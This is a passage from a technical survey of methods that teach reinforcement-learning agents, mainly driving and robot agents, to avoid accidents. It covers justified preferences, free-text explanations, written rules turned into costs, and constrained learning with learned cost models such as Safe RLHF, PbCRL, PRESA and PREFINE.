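The default label had started to include judgements about safety. People tended to reject clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ended before it got there. No accident had happened, so the program treated these answers as ordinary preferences. Lowering the default weight therefore reduced their influence along with the preference for speed. Whether an answer counts as being about safety or performance depends on where the clip ends. A longer clip of the same behaviour might have shown the collision and produced a safety label.

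The researchers therefore kept the default weight at 1 in most of these tests. The preset for potholes and cars on ilkaza's code page uses the same default weight, with 1 for grass and 0.98 for potholes and cars. Theorem 1 requires safety weights above the default weight, so it does not apply to this setting. By the calculation above, a preference for avoiding a crash has a target of 3.89 under these weights, while a preference for faster driving has no upper limit.

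Some dangers also caused others. When the researchers lowered only the car weight, to 0.98, the agent hit more potholes. It still tried to avoid them, but collisions with other cars often pushed it into one. The researchers call this the *carry-over effect*. It was stronger with a car weight of 0.75, when frequent collisions pushed the agent off its route. The effect also worked in reverse, because with a lower pothole weight the agent slowed down in potholes more often and other cars ran into it from behind or from the side.

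An operator therefore cannot set each weight by considering one danger alone. Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that standard weights will emerge for common tasks and that human operators will make final adjustments before training. They also suggest learning the weights by optimisation. Both approaches require a way to measure accident rates. The researchers measured them in the original game, but doing the same in a dangerous task would cause the accidents that the tuning aims to prevent.

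### Mistakes and disagreements

DROPJ is less sensitive than plain comparisons to mistakes about which safe clip is better. To test this, Kazantzidis and colleagues took *non-critical* pairs, in which the car stays on the road in both clips, and changed 60% of the answers at random, using the same pairs for each method. Both kinds of plain comparison performed significantly worse. DROPJ's return fell less, and its grass rate stayed close to the minimum.

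Much of the difference comes from the labels. If a person accidentally chooses the wrong safe clip, DROPJ's label changes from 0.75 to 0.25, half as much as the change from 1 to 0 in a plain comparison. Such a mistake also can't produce DROPJ's extreme labels, which are reserved for safety under the main weights.

Mistakes about *critical* pairs, in which at least one clip is unsafe, did much more damage. DROPJ's grass rate was somewhat robust when up to 10% of these answers were wrong. Beyond 15%, performance broke down for both DROPJ and the plain comparisons. With a safety weight of 1, a wrong answer pushes the difference between the two clips in the wrong direction without limit. A lower safety weight would reduce the effect of the mistake, but in the grid of weights it also led to far more driving on the grass.

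A second annotator then judged all 600 of the first annotator's pairs. The table shows how far their answers matched.

| | Pairs | Same answer | Different answers | Only one skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe clip | 325 | 287 | 6 | 32 |
| Two safe clips | 103 | 75 | 22 | 6 |
| Skipped by both | 172 | – | – | – |

Among the pairs that both annotators answered, they disagreed on 2% of the critical ones and 23% of the non-critical ones. If a skip by only one annotator counts as a disagreement, the figures rise to 12% and 27%. These rates leave out the 172 pairs that both skipped, so they describe agreement on the clearer cases. The annotators mostly differed over ambiguous driving, such as passing close to the kerb, or over how badly a hallucination had spoiled the clip. A few of the critical disagreements were oversights.

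The researchers trained a second DROPJ model on the new answers. Its mean return was 2,086, which did not differ significantly from the first model's (p = 0.677), and its grass rate was zero. The car approached the edge of the road slightly more often. The researchers think this was because the second annotator had treated most borderline cases as safe, while the first had marked them as unsafe or skipped them.

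The 2% disagreement is well below the level at which DROPJ broke down, but the two figures measure different kinds of error. The artificial errors were random, so correct answers about similar clips could partly compensate for them. Real errors may all involve the same type of situation. Someone who regularly overlooks faint potholes may get every answer about them wrong while the overall error rate stays low. Both annotators also understood the instructions equally well, and less prepared people might disagree more.

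Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried an automatic check for mistakes. They first trained several reward models on answers known to be correct. For each new pair of clips, these models predict the probability that the person prefers the first clip. The program accepts the person's answer if its label is close to the average prediction and the predictions vary little between models. Otherwise it prompts the person to look again. For example, if the predictions average 0.97 and vary little, the program accepts a label of 1 but prompts the person to recheck a label of 0.

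Limits between 0.01 and 0.1 for both measures picked out debatable answers without constantly interrupting the person. Looser limits were enough to catch obvious slips. The researchers ran only a preliminary test, deliberately corrupting some answers after collecting them, and did not report how many errors the check found or missed.

The check works best for isolated slips. If the people who supplied the first answers all misunderstood a hazard, the models would learn the same misunderstanding, and the check might later flag correct answers. For an unfamiliar hazard, the models' predictions would probably differ, and the program would prompt the person to review the answer even if it was right. This takes a few seconds and directs attention to a case where a mistake could be serious.

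## Explanations and safety rules in free-form language

DROPJ's designers decide in advance which reasons a person can give. If the list contains grass, potholes and other cars, and a clip shows the car skidding on ice, the person has to pick the closest entry or leave the reason at "Default". With free text, they can write that the car skidded on ice. But a reward model learns from numbers, so a program has to translate the sentence into a label, a set of moments in the clip or a penalty.

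### One sentence with several readings

Suppose a person compares two Car Racing clips and writes, "I prefer the second clip because the first car cut the corner." This explanation could mean at least four things.

| What the person may have seen | What the agent should learn | What a wrong translation would teach |
|---|---|---|
| The car drove over the grass inside the bend | Stay on the road, for safety | If read as a matter of style, that grass is a minor fault |
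| The car stayed on the road but came close to the inside kerb | Keep a margin from the kerb | If read as leaving the road, that a legal racing line is an accident |
| The car skipped part of the track | Cover every tile | If read as a safety reason, that missing a tile is as bad as a crash |
| The car took the bend too fast | Brake before bends | If read as a matter of position, that speed is fine in the middle of the road |

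The answer to DROPJ's question about whether the first clip is safe would distinguish crossing the grass from skipping a tile, but the designers would not learn from it that the problem involved corners.

### From explanations to moments in a clip

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) uses a language model to find the moments that an explanation refers to. A person compares two clips and may add a sentence about why they prefer one. GPT-4 receives the sentence and a short list of features that the designers chose for the task. For each feature the sentence mentions, it returns the feature's name, whether the person approved, and whether the value was high or low. For a robot moving among people, the features were distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed. One participant wrote that the robot came less close to hitting a person or wall and moved more slowly, and GPT-4 returned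 "distance to human, positive, high" and "speed, positive, low".

Another program measures each feature at every step of the preferred clip and marks the stretch where the value was highest or lowest, which narrows down the steps that led the person to prefer the clip. Training then adds two terms to the usual comparison loss, one that raises the reward in stretches the person approved of and one that lowers it in stretches they disliked.

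The program searches only the preferred clip. In the example above, the first car cut the corner and the person preferred the second clip, so the program would never mark the moment they objected to. At best, it would mark where the second car was farthest from the inside kerb. If the list had no feature for corners or kerbs, GPT-4 should return nothing, and the answer would count as a plain comparison.

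Holk and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated running cheetah and a reaching arm. A program gave the answers and got 10% of them wrong. Agents learned faster from 200 comparisons with explanations than from 400 without. The program named the relevant feature directly, so these tests involved no language. For the cheetah, that feature was forward speed, which is most of what the task rewards, so the explanations nearly revealed the reward.

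In a test with real explanations, forty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of videos of a simulated robot passing three people to reach a star. Half of the participants could add reasons, and they did so for 61% of their preferences. The agent trained on their 400 answers reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the agent trained on the other half's 400 answers, which had no reasons. The two groups may have spent different amounts of time on their answers.

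The researchers also trained an agent using only the safety-related features. This agent kept a strong "social force", a setting that pushes the robot away from people, while the agent trained on plain comparisons weakened it over time. This suggests that the first agent was more cautious, but the researchers did not report how often either robot hit someone or came too close.

### What the person leaves out

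Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what an explanation omits. They assume that if a person names the features behind a choice between two options, the other features did not affect it. The program can then swap those other features between the options and treat the person's choice as unchanged.

Suppose one mushroom has a poison level of 0 and a weight of 1, and another has a poison level of 10 and a weight of 2. The person prefers the first because of the poison. The program swaps the weights to create a new pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records that the person prefers the first of these too. If each mushroom has six features and the person mentions only one, the program can swap any combination of the other five, which gives up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra pairs from one answer.

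The researchers tested this with 36 people in three groups of twelve. Each person judged 30 pairs of mushrooms using scoring rules the researchers gave them. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared each feature, and the third did both and described which features mattered. The descriptions led to more accurate reward models from fewer pairs, especially when only one feature counted.

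The group that wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer than the group that only compared mushrooms (p = 0.41), but the group that compared features without describing them did (p = 0.03). This is odd, because the people who wrote descriptions also had to compare the features. Twelve people per group were probably too few to measure the effort reliably.

The assumption about omitted features could be dangerous in driving. Suppose the first car cuts the corner and passes close to a pedestrian, while the second does neither. The person prefers the second car but mentions only the corner. The program would then swap the distances to the pedestrian and record that the person prefers a car that stays in its lane and nearly hits someone to one that cuts the corner and leaves plenty of room. Peng and colleagues swap only values that appear in the two options, which is more cautious than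 trying every possible value but would not prevent this mistake.

The swap is also harder to make in a driving clip. A mushroom's colour can be changed without changing its weight, but changing a car's speed also changes where it ends up, so each swap would require a new simulation. The experiments avoided this difficulty because they involved single choices between mushrooms or flights, with no dynamics.

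### Comparative remarks

A remark such as "slower near the edge" makes sense after a single clip because it describes how a better one would differ. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) used such remarks to train a reward model in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*.

They first collected pairs of robot trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and another turns a sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training minimises

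L = −ln σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is small when ψ points in the direction from A to B. These sentences express no preference, so "move faster" is a correct description even if nobody wants the robot to move faster.

A person then watches one trajectory and suggests an improvement. The program computes φ + ψ, which represents an imagined trajectory with that improvement. Through the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns that the person prefers the imagined trajectory to the one they watched. It also learns that they prefer it to the trajectories imagined from other remarks, because they presumably mentioned the most useful change.

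Suppose the two numbers in each list stand for speed and distance from the edge. A clip at (0.8, 0.1) shows a fast car near the edge. If "farther from the edge" is (0, 1), adding it to the clip gives an imagined improvement at (0.8, 1.1). If "slower" is (−1, 0), adding it instead gives (−0.2, 0.1). The reward model learns to score (0.8, 1.1) above both the original clip and (−0.2, 0.1).

The remark "slower near the edge" is harder to represent because the car should slow down only in certain places. Each training sentence in the experiments described a change in one feature, such as speed or distance to an object. Encoders trained on such sentences might represent the remark as just "slower", and the car would then learn to drive slowly everywhere.

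Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 remarks and, in a separate session, 20 comparisons. A remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing, probably in part because the person watched one trajectory instead of two. Participants scored the language method 23.9% higher on average. They also gave higher ratings to the trajectories it selected (p < 0.05 over the whole session), although these ratings fell between the fifth and tenth remarks. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks.

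The robot could choose only among previously recorded trajectories, and the method can interpret only remarks about objects in its training data. A danger therefore has to appear in the recordings before a person's remark about it can have any effect. To include the pan in the data, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories that avoided it with varying success. They measured time and ratings, but not how often the arm passed over the pan. In simulation, the two networks matched a new sentence to the direction of a change in 83% to 85% of cases.

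### Written rules as costs

People can also write a rule before they see any clip. A program then converts the rule into a cost for constrained reinforcement learning.

For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to write 984 rules for a grid containing lava, water and grass. Some rules limited the number of visits to a hazard, and some set a minimum distance from it. Others, such as a ban on stepping in water after walking on grass, applied only after a particular event.

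The POLCO system has an interpreter that combines the rule with the agent's view of the nearest 7 × 7 cells. It produces a limit on visits to forbidden cells and a *mask*, which has a 1 for each forbidden cell and a 0 for the rest. If the rule allows five steps on lava, the mask marks the lava cells and the limit is 5, so an agent that steps on lava seven times exceeds the limit by 2.

The researchers trained the interpreter on data from an agent that moved at random while the game recorded each violation. They then trained the policy to collect objects, using the game's reward and the interpreter's predicted costs. Finally, they changed the rewards and supplied rules with new wording. In the grid and a simulated robot task, POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. POLCO used a small network to read the rules and predates today's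 language models, so these results are little evidence of how well current models would interpret a rule.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for recorded violations. GPT-3.5 first shortens the rule to its essential meaning. A smaller language model then turns the short rule and a text description of what the agent has just done into separate lists of numbers. The cost is 1 if the cosine similarity between the two lists exceeds a threshold (0.4 in the grid), and 0 otherwise.

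After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model to recognise rules with the same meaning, the program detected 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. In a grid with a single safe path through lava, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 times without the shortening step. The method worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each step broke the rule, but GPT-4 is now an old model.

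Judging violations by similarity can produce false alarms. A description of an agent walking beside lava could resemble a rule against touching lava, even though the agent is obeying it. Lou and colleagues suggest that such false alarms made some agents more cautious than agents trained with the true costs. Missed violations are more serious. Designers wrote the templates for the descriptions, so a rule about ice would have no effect if no template mentioned ice.

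Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning constraints from good and bad demonstrations instead of asking for a rule. They tested this in a 25-cell grid, where the agent received its position as text and had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden cell. The program learned the probability that each move would lead into danger, so the experiment did not involve translating a written rule.

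With a small language model as the agent, the learned constraint led to no violations, but the agent reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes. With a hand-written constraint, the agent succeeded in 90% of episodes, with 0.08 violations per episode. The reported spread implies that, with the learned constraint, the agent succeeded in every episode of two of the ten runs and in none of the episodes of the other eight. An agent can avoid every violation by staying away from the goal, so the lack of violations is weak evidence of safe behaviour.

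### Recent work on reasons for robots and cars

The experiments on mushrooms, the robot arm and the robot among people suggest that reasons can reduce the number of questions or the time each one takes, but none measured whether reasons prevented accidents. The clearest evidence that reasons make an agent safer still comes from DROPJ, which uses fixed questions. Its annotators gave as many answers as those who made plain comparisons.

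*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses free text to address the misleading cues that Tien and colleagues studied. It pairs each comparison with a written reason, so that the reward model relies on the cause the person named rather than on something that merely accompanied it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to fixed tags, such as safety, smoothness and predictability, and trains one network to predict both the preference and the tag. The paper claims that this gives richer supervision than preferences alone and helps robots balance safety with performance.

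Two other projects have the robot explain what it needs to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names a feature it is unsure about and asks for a corrective demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), it names the feature, such as its distance from a laptop, before a series of ten comparisons. This could prevent some vague answers, because the person knows what the question is about. But the robot can ask only about features it already represents, so the person would still have to point out any unforeseen danger. *Asking Smarter Questions* shows its clips in simulation, because a safety filter on the real robot would hide the bad behaviour that people need to judge.

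In driving, vision-language models, which process both images and text, can replace the human judge. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model with about a billion parameters to examine the view from the front of the car, write out its reasoning and score a planned trajectory. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) continuously compares camera images with written descriptions of good and bad situations. It runs a larger, slower model only when a situation appears critical, and combines the results with measurements from the vehicle.

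### How translations fail

Even an accurate translator cannot recover what a vague sentence leaves out. The remark about the corner omits how serious the fault was and whether the person would still have objected if the second car had been much slower. A program could ask the person to confirm its interpretation, but this would take up some of the time that free text is meant to save.

Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's translations with those of a human labeller. GPT-4 correctly identified the features in 86% of cases, whether the person approved or disapproved in 77%, and whether the value was high or low in 80%. About 12% of the features it reported were ones the person had not mentioned. It also translated similar sentences differently. When another participant praised a robot for keeping its distance and moving slowly, GPT-4 returned "speed, negative, high" instead of "speed, positive,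 low". Both favour slow movement, but the first marks the fastest stretch of the clip as bad, while the second marks the slowest as good.

Many of the errors matched the prompt's general description of the robot's task. GPT-4 had apparently filled in a reason that suited the task instead of the one the person gave. The researchers note that this can be helpful. But it is risky for safety, because free text is supposed to capture unusual objections. Newer language models would probably make fewer translation errors, but they could not mark a danger that the designers had provided no way to measure.

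A person's stated reason may also differ from what drove their choice. Someone might prefer a clip because the driving looked smooth, but mention the corner because it is easier to describe. In the *PREDILECT* study, participants explained their choice after making it, with only the preferred video still on the screen, which made it easier to describe the good clip than to recall what was wrong with the other one. The mushroom study could not show how often reasons are mistaken, because participants were following scoring rules the researchers had given them.

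A wrong explanation can do more harm than no explanation. Even when the comparison is correct, a wrong explanation makes the program mark the wrong moments or create false pairs. Designers can limit the harm by giving explanations less weight than comparisons in the training loss, but this also reduces the benefit of correct explanations.

Reasons written by a model may also be persuasive without accurately explaining the score. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that driving systems built on vision-language models may see objects that are not there or misread traffic. They might then brake needlessly or miss a pedestrian. Blurred clips from a world model could make such mistakes more likely. Like a human annotator, a model may also overlook the same hazard in every clip. Model-written reasons could help people find doubtful clips, but they cannot show what people consider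 unsafe unless someone checks them against human judgements.

### Known rewards and simulators

The methods that translate rules into costs assume more about the task than those that learn from explanations.

| | Task reward | How the agent was trained or tested | What the translation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holk and colleagues | Learned from people | In a simulator | A formula for measuring each feature |
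| Peng and colleagues | Learned from people | On single choices, without dynamics | A list of features |
| Yang, Jun and colleagues | Learned from people | By selecting recorded trajectories | Pairs of trajectories with descriptions |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Known | In a simulator | Records of true violations |
| Lou and colleagues | Known | In a simulator | A text description of every step |
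| Chua and colleagues | Known | In a simulator | Good and bad demonstrations |

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a known task reward, to which it adds the reward learned from people.

A learned world model could replace the simulators, so that agents break rules only in the model's predictions. People would then have to label the violations for POLCO's interpreter, because no game would record them. The method of Lou and colleagues would need a program that accurately describes the predicted images, including any hazard the rule mentions. Both methods would still need a reward model trained on human answers, because a rule about what to avoid does not specify what the agent should achieve.

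## Learning a safety constraint separate from the reward

DROPJ's justification weights act as a soft penalty on unsafe behaviour but do not limit how often it may happen. Constrained reinforcement learning sets such a limit by capping a cost that is separate from the reward. POLCO and similar systems derive this cost from written rules, whereas the methods in this section learn it from judgements of behaviour.

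### Penalties and limits

Researchers describe this problem as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary decision process. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the episodes that π produces. In Car Racing, the cost could be 1 for each step on the grass and 0 for every other step. Without discounting, J_C would then be the average number of steps on the grass per episode.

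Suppose each episode has one corner that the car can cut by driving on the grass for ten steps. The table compares the best policy under a fixed penalty of 5 points per step on the grass, or 50 points per cut, with the best policy under a limit of two such steps per episode on average.

| Points gained by cutting the corner | With the fixed penalty | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Never cuts | Cuts in 20% of episodes |
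| 60 | Always cuts | Cuts in 20% of episodes |
| 600 | Always cuts | Cuts in 20% of episodes |

A large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty but leaves the limit unchanged. The penalty can be stricter when the gain is small. With a gain of only 40 points, the penalty keeps the car on the road, while the limit still allows some cutting.

The *Lagrangian method* enforces a limit with a penalty that adjusts during training. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where the multiplier λ is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round, the program updates the price:

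λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Suppose the gain in the example is 60 points, the step size η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The car cuts every corner at first, so λ rises by 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8 per round. After eight rounds λ is 6.4 and the penalty for a cut reaches 64 points, more than the gain, so the car stops cutting. The cost is now below the limit, so λ falls by 0.2 per round until it drops below 6 and the car starts cutting again. Over many rounds the car cuts about a fifth of the time, as the limit allows, but it keeps switching between cutting every corner and cutting none. Smaller steps and gradual policy changes reduce these swings. The program also has to measure the cost of each new policy, so the agent commits violations while it learns.

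A limit on the average still permits individual violations. An average of two steps on the grass could mean two steps in every episode, or forty in one episode out of twenty. The limits in common benchmarks are far from zero. In the simulated Goal task that Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a robot may hit obstacles an average of 20 times per 1,000-step episode. A limit of zero would rule out every violation if costs are never negative, but the multiplier could then never fall, because J_C − d would never be below zero.

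### From separate judgements to a cost model

Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2024 to make language models helpful and harmless. People compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then used both to train the language model with constrained reinforcement learning.

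The cost model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the sign reversed, so an option with a lower total cost C is more likely to win a comparison. As with a reward, comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the cost. The safety labels set that level, without which a limit is meaningless. Li and colleagues explain that a label can be treated as a comparison with an imaginary case exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set to 0. The probability that a person calls something safe is then σ(−C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is 88% for a cost of −2 and 12% for a cost of 2.

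Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a small language model, with another language model as the judge. Safe RLHF won 76.5% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 79.4% for helpfulness, compared with 60.7% and 72.5% for training without a cost limit.

The approach is harder to apply to driving. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) point out that a language model's answer counts as a single decision in this kind of training, whereas a machine makes a long series of decisions that affect one another. Errors in the reward and cost models can therefore accumulate. If a cost model underestimates the cost of each step by 0.02, the total over 1,000 steps is 20 too low, which equals the limit in the Goal task.

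### Finding the unsafe steps

Labelling a whole trajectory takes less work than labelling every step, but the label does not show which step was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF) in 2024. It learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state from labels on longer stretches of behaviour, but in more complex tasks people have to label individual states. The method assumes that the designers know the task reward and the cost limit.

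Li and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested RLSF with feedback on trajectories and found that it greatly overestimated the danger. In the Goal task, its learned cost was about 90 per episode while the true cost was 8, so at least nine in ten of the violations it counted were false. The agent kept trying to reduce them and earned a return of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent trained on the true costs. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the labelled stretches.

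*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) is designed for tasks in which the cost function, the limit and even the number of safety rules are unknown. Each trajectory has a single label, safe or unsafe. The model, TraCeS, gives every step a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores to obtain the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. If five steps score 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the probability is 0.4, and the third step lowers it the most. A score of 1 means that the step added no danger, even if the trajectory was already unsafe.

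Because no score can exceed 1, a later step cannot make up for an earlier violation. This suits collisions better than near misses from which the driver recovers.

TraCeS requires an average safety probability of at least 0.9, which roughly means that nine out of ten trajectories must be safe. For training, Low and Kumar replace this with a condition on logarithms, so that the contributions of the steps add up like ordinary costs:

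E[Σ ln(step score)] ≥ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105.

The new condition is stricter because it gives more weight to a single very dangerous trajectory. Suppose nine trajectories are certainly safe and the tenth has a safety probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.901, which meets the original requirement, but the average logarithm is −0.46, which fails the new one.

However, the method discounts later steps, which can undo this advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 300 steps into an episode counts only 5% as much as one at the start. Satisfying the discounted condition therefore does not guarantee that nine in ten trajectories are safe.

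Low and Kumar report that, in a range of simulated control tasks, TraCeS performed almost as well as an agent that knew the true constraints. A script with access to the true costs supplied all the labels, so the tests did not involve human disagreement or mistakes.

### Rankings that hide serious accidents

A cost model can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose nine trajectories have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200. The average is 29, above a limit of 20. If the model predicts 10 for each of the nine and 40 for the worst, the ranking is still correct, but the predicted average is 13 and the policy appears safe.

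Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because safety costs often have a *heavy tail*, meaning a few trajectories are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is often in a position to hit another. In their experiments, the standard Bradley-Terry model produced a more symmetrical distribution of costs that left out much of the tail.

PbCRL adds a *dead zone* of width δ above the limit. For an unsafe trajectory with predicted cost C, ordinary training with safety labels uses the loss −ln σ(C), while PbCRL uses −ln σ(C − δ). At C = 2, the slope of the ordinary loss is −0.12. With δ = 1, the slope of PbCRL's loss is −0.27, so training raises the predicted cost more than twice as strongly.

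Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone always gives an unsafe trajectory a higher predicted cost. They call the result a heavier tail. But adding the same amount to every unsafe trajectory would also satisfy their theorem, so the proof does not show that the model recovers the true distribution. They do report that PbCRL's predicted distributions were the closest to the true ones in the three navigation tasks.

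The table gives the average true cost in these tasks, followed by the return.

| Source of the cost | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) | Button (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 20.7; 23.5 | 36.2; 4.8 | 38.3; 9.0 |
| PbCRL | 18.5; 23.4 | 34.9; 3.2 | 37.5; 8.7 |
| Safe RLHF's cost learning | 27.0; 24.3 | 41.9; 4.1 | 50.8; 9.0 |
| RLSF | 8.2; 5.8 | 20.1; 1.1 | 4.3; −2.0 |

PbCRL's average cost was also within the limit in three walking and running tasks and two driving tasks. These averages are over five runs. In the Push task, the runs' costs varied by about 3 around a mean just below the limit, so some runs probably exceeded it.

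The choice of δ determined whether the agent respected the limit. In the Goal task, the true cost was 28.1 without a dead zone, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. The researchers could compare these settings because the simulator reported the true costs. PbCRL also adjusts δ during policy training by comparing the share of trajectories that the model classifies as unsafe with the share labelled unsafe.

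For that adjustment, the agent must act in the environment and someone must label the results. When the researchers trained the cost model only on labels collected in advance, the true cost rose to 22.7 in the Goal task and 37.5 in the Push task, both above the limit. This result is more relevant to an agent that must not have accidents while it learns.

PbCRL also needs a known task reward and a lot of feedback. A program answered 20,000 queries without errors, 18,000 of them before policy training. The recordings for those queries came from an agent trained with the true costs, which a real task would not provide.

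### Learning from recordings alone

PRESA, the method of Gong and colleagues, learns a policy entirely from recordings. A person judges which of two clips shows more progress and separately labels each clip as safe or unsafe. PRESA trains the policy directly on these judgments, without training reward and cost models.

The program first trains a policy π₀ to imitate the recordings. It then gives each clip the score

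ψ = β Σ γᵗ ln(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)),

which is positive if the new policy π is more likely than π₀ to take the recorded actions. Subtracting the average score of all clips gives u, and the probability that the policy classifies the clip as safe is σ(u). Suppose the new policy is half as likely as π₀ to take each of the ten actions in an unsafe clip. With β = 0.2, no discounting and an average score of 0, u is −1.39, so the policy classifies the clip as unsafe with a probability of 80%.

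PRESA requires the average probability of a correct classification to reach a set level, usually 0.9 or 0.95. Under this constraint, it fits the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, again using action probabilities instead of rewards. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two aims.

This constraint applies to how the policy classifies recorded clips, so it does not directly limit accidents. Gong and colleagues prove that the average classification score will be similar on new clips from the same source if there are enough recordings and the set of possible policies is not too complex. But the finished policy may reach situations the recordings do not cover.

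The researchers tested PRESA on 38 simulated tasks. For each task, they used 10,000 pairs of clips, with answers generated by a program. They divided each cost by the task's limit, so a value above 1 is a violation. The table shows the number of tasks in which each method's average cost exceeded the limit.

| Method | Information used | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRESA | Comparisons and safety labels | 7 of 38 |
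| Safe RLHF, adapted to recordings | Comparisons and safety labels | 26 of 38 |
| The same policy learner without learned models | True rewards and costs | 17 of 38 |
| Copying safe recordings | True costs | 7 of 38 |

The policy learner that Gong and colleagues used for Safe RLHF often exceeded the cost limit even when given the true rewards and costs, so errors in the learned models explain only part of Safe RLHF's poor result. PRESA's failures were concentrated in one group of 21 tasks, where its average cost was 1.23. Copying whole recordings with an acceptable total cost was equally safe by this count and earned a higher average reward in two of the three groups of tasks. This much simpler method is a serious competitor to PRESA where people can label complete recordings.

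PRESA is the only method here whose developers tested it on control tasks with human labels. In two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn, human evaluators judged 85% of PRESA's drives to be safe, compared with 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF and 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences that combined progress and safety. The comparison with that policy is the best test of whether to ask about safety separately, but it is small. The percentages are consistent with about 30 drives per task, which would make the difference at the intersection two drives.

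DROPJ never asks about progress when one clip is unsafe, but another experiment by Gong and colleagues suggests that people's judgements of progress in unsafe clips can be useful. They removed from PRESA's data every pair in which both clips were unsafe or the unsafe clip had made more progress. In a group of eight tasks, the average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77, though having less data may also have contributed.

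### Fine-tuning an existing policy

Sometimes an operator already has a policy that performs well but takes too many risks. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) developed *PREFINE* to make such a policy safer using 100 safe and 20 unsafe recordings, without acting in the environment.

At each recorded state, the program samples an alternative action a′ from the current policy. If the recording is safe, training treats the recorded action a as preferred and a′ as rejected. If it is unsafe, the roles are reversed. For a safe recording, the loss is

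−ln σ(β[ln(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) − ln(π(a′ | s)/π₀(a′ | s))]) − k ln π(a | s),

where π₀ is the original policy and k sets the weight of the last term. The first term favours the safe action over the alternative. The last term makes the policy imitate the safe recordings, which also earned high rewards. Without it, the agent's return collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

Nobody checks whether the alternative action is better or worse. If the policy proposed a safe action in a state from a safe recording, training would still reject it. In one task, the researchers found that the safety labels contradicted each other in about 70% of comparisons at the start of training and 62% later.

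PREFINE brought the average cost within the limit in 11 of 12 simulated tasks, although the original policies had exceeded it in all 12. In the remaining task, a car driving in a circle, the cost was 1.23 times the limit. The average reward across the 12 tasks fell by about a quarter, and in one task the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41, though Verma and colleagues describe the performance as expert-level.

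The recorded costs, rather than people, determined which recordings were safe. Training uses the cost limit only to sort the recordings, so an operator who wants a stricter policy has to sort them again. The original policy also learned from recordings chosen for their high rewards. Without a reward function, people would have to judge both progress and safety before PREFINE could begin.

### What the methods assume

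In the table, "interaction" means that the agent acts in the environment during training. The environment was a simulator for every method except Safe RLHF, where the agent writes answers. The RLSF results come from the tests by Li and colleagues.

| Method | Reward | Cost and limit | Interaction | Feedback | Benchmark | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned | Both learned | Yes | Comparisons and safety labels from people | Language-model answers | Over the limit in 5 of 6 control tasks when adapted by Li and colleagues |
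| RLSF | Known | Cost learned, limit known | Yes | Safety labels on states or longer stretches | Safety Gymnasium | Within the limit in 6 of 6 tasks, with low returns |
| TraCeS | Known | Both learned | Yes | One safety label per trajectory, from a script | Simulated control tasks | Close to training with true costs, according to its developers |
| PbCRL | Known | Both learned | Yes | Comparisons and safety labels, from a program | Safety Gymnasium and highway driving | Within the limit in 8 of 8 tasks |
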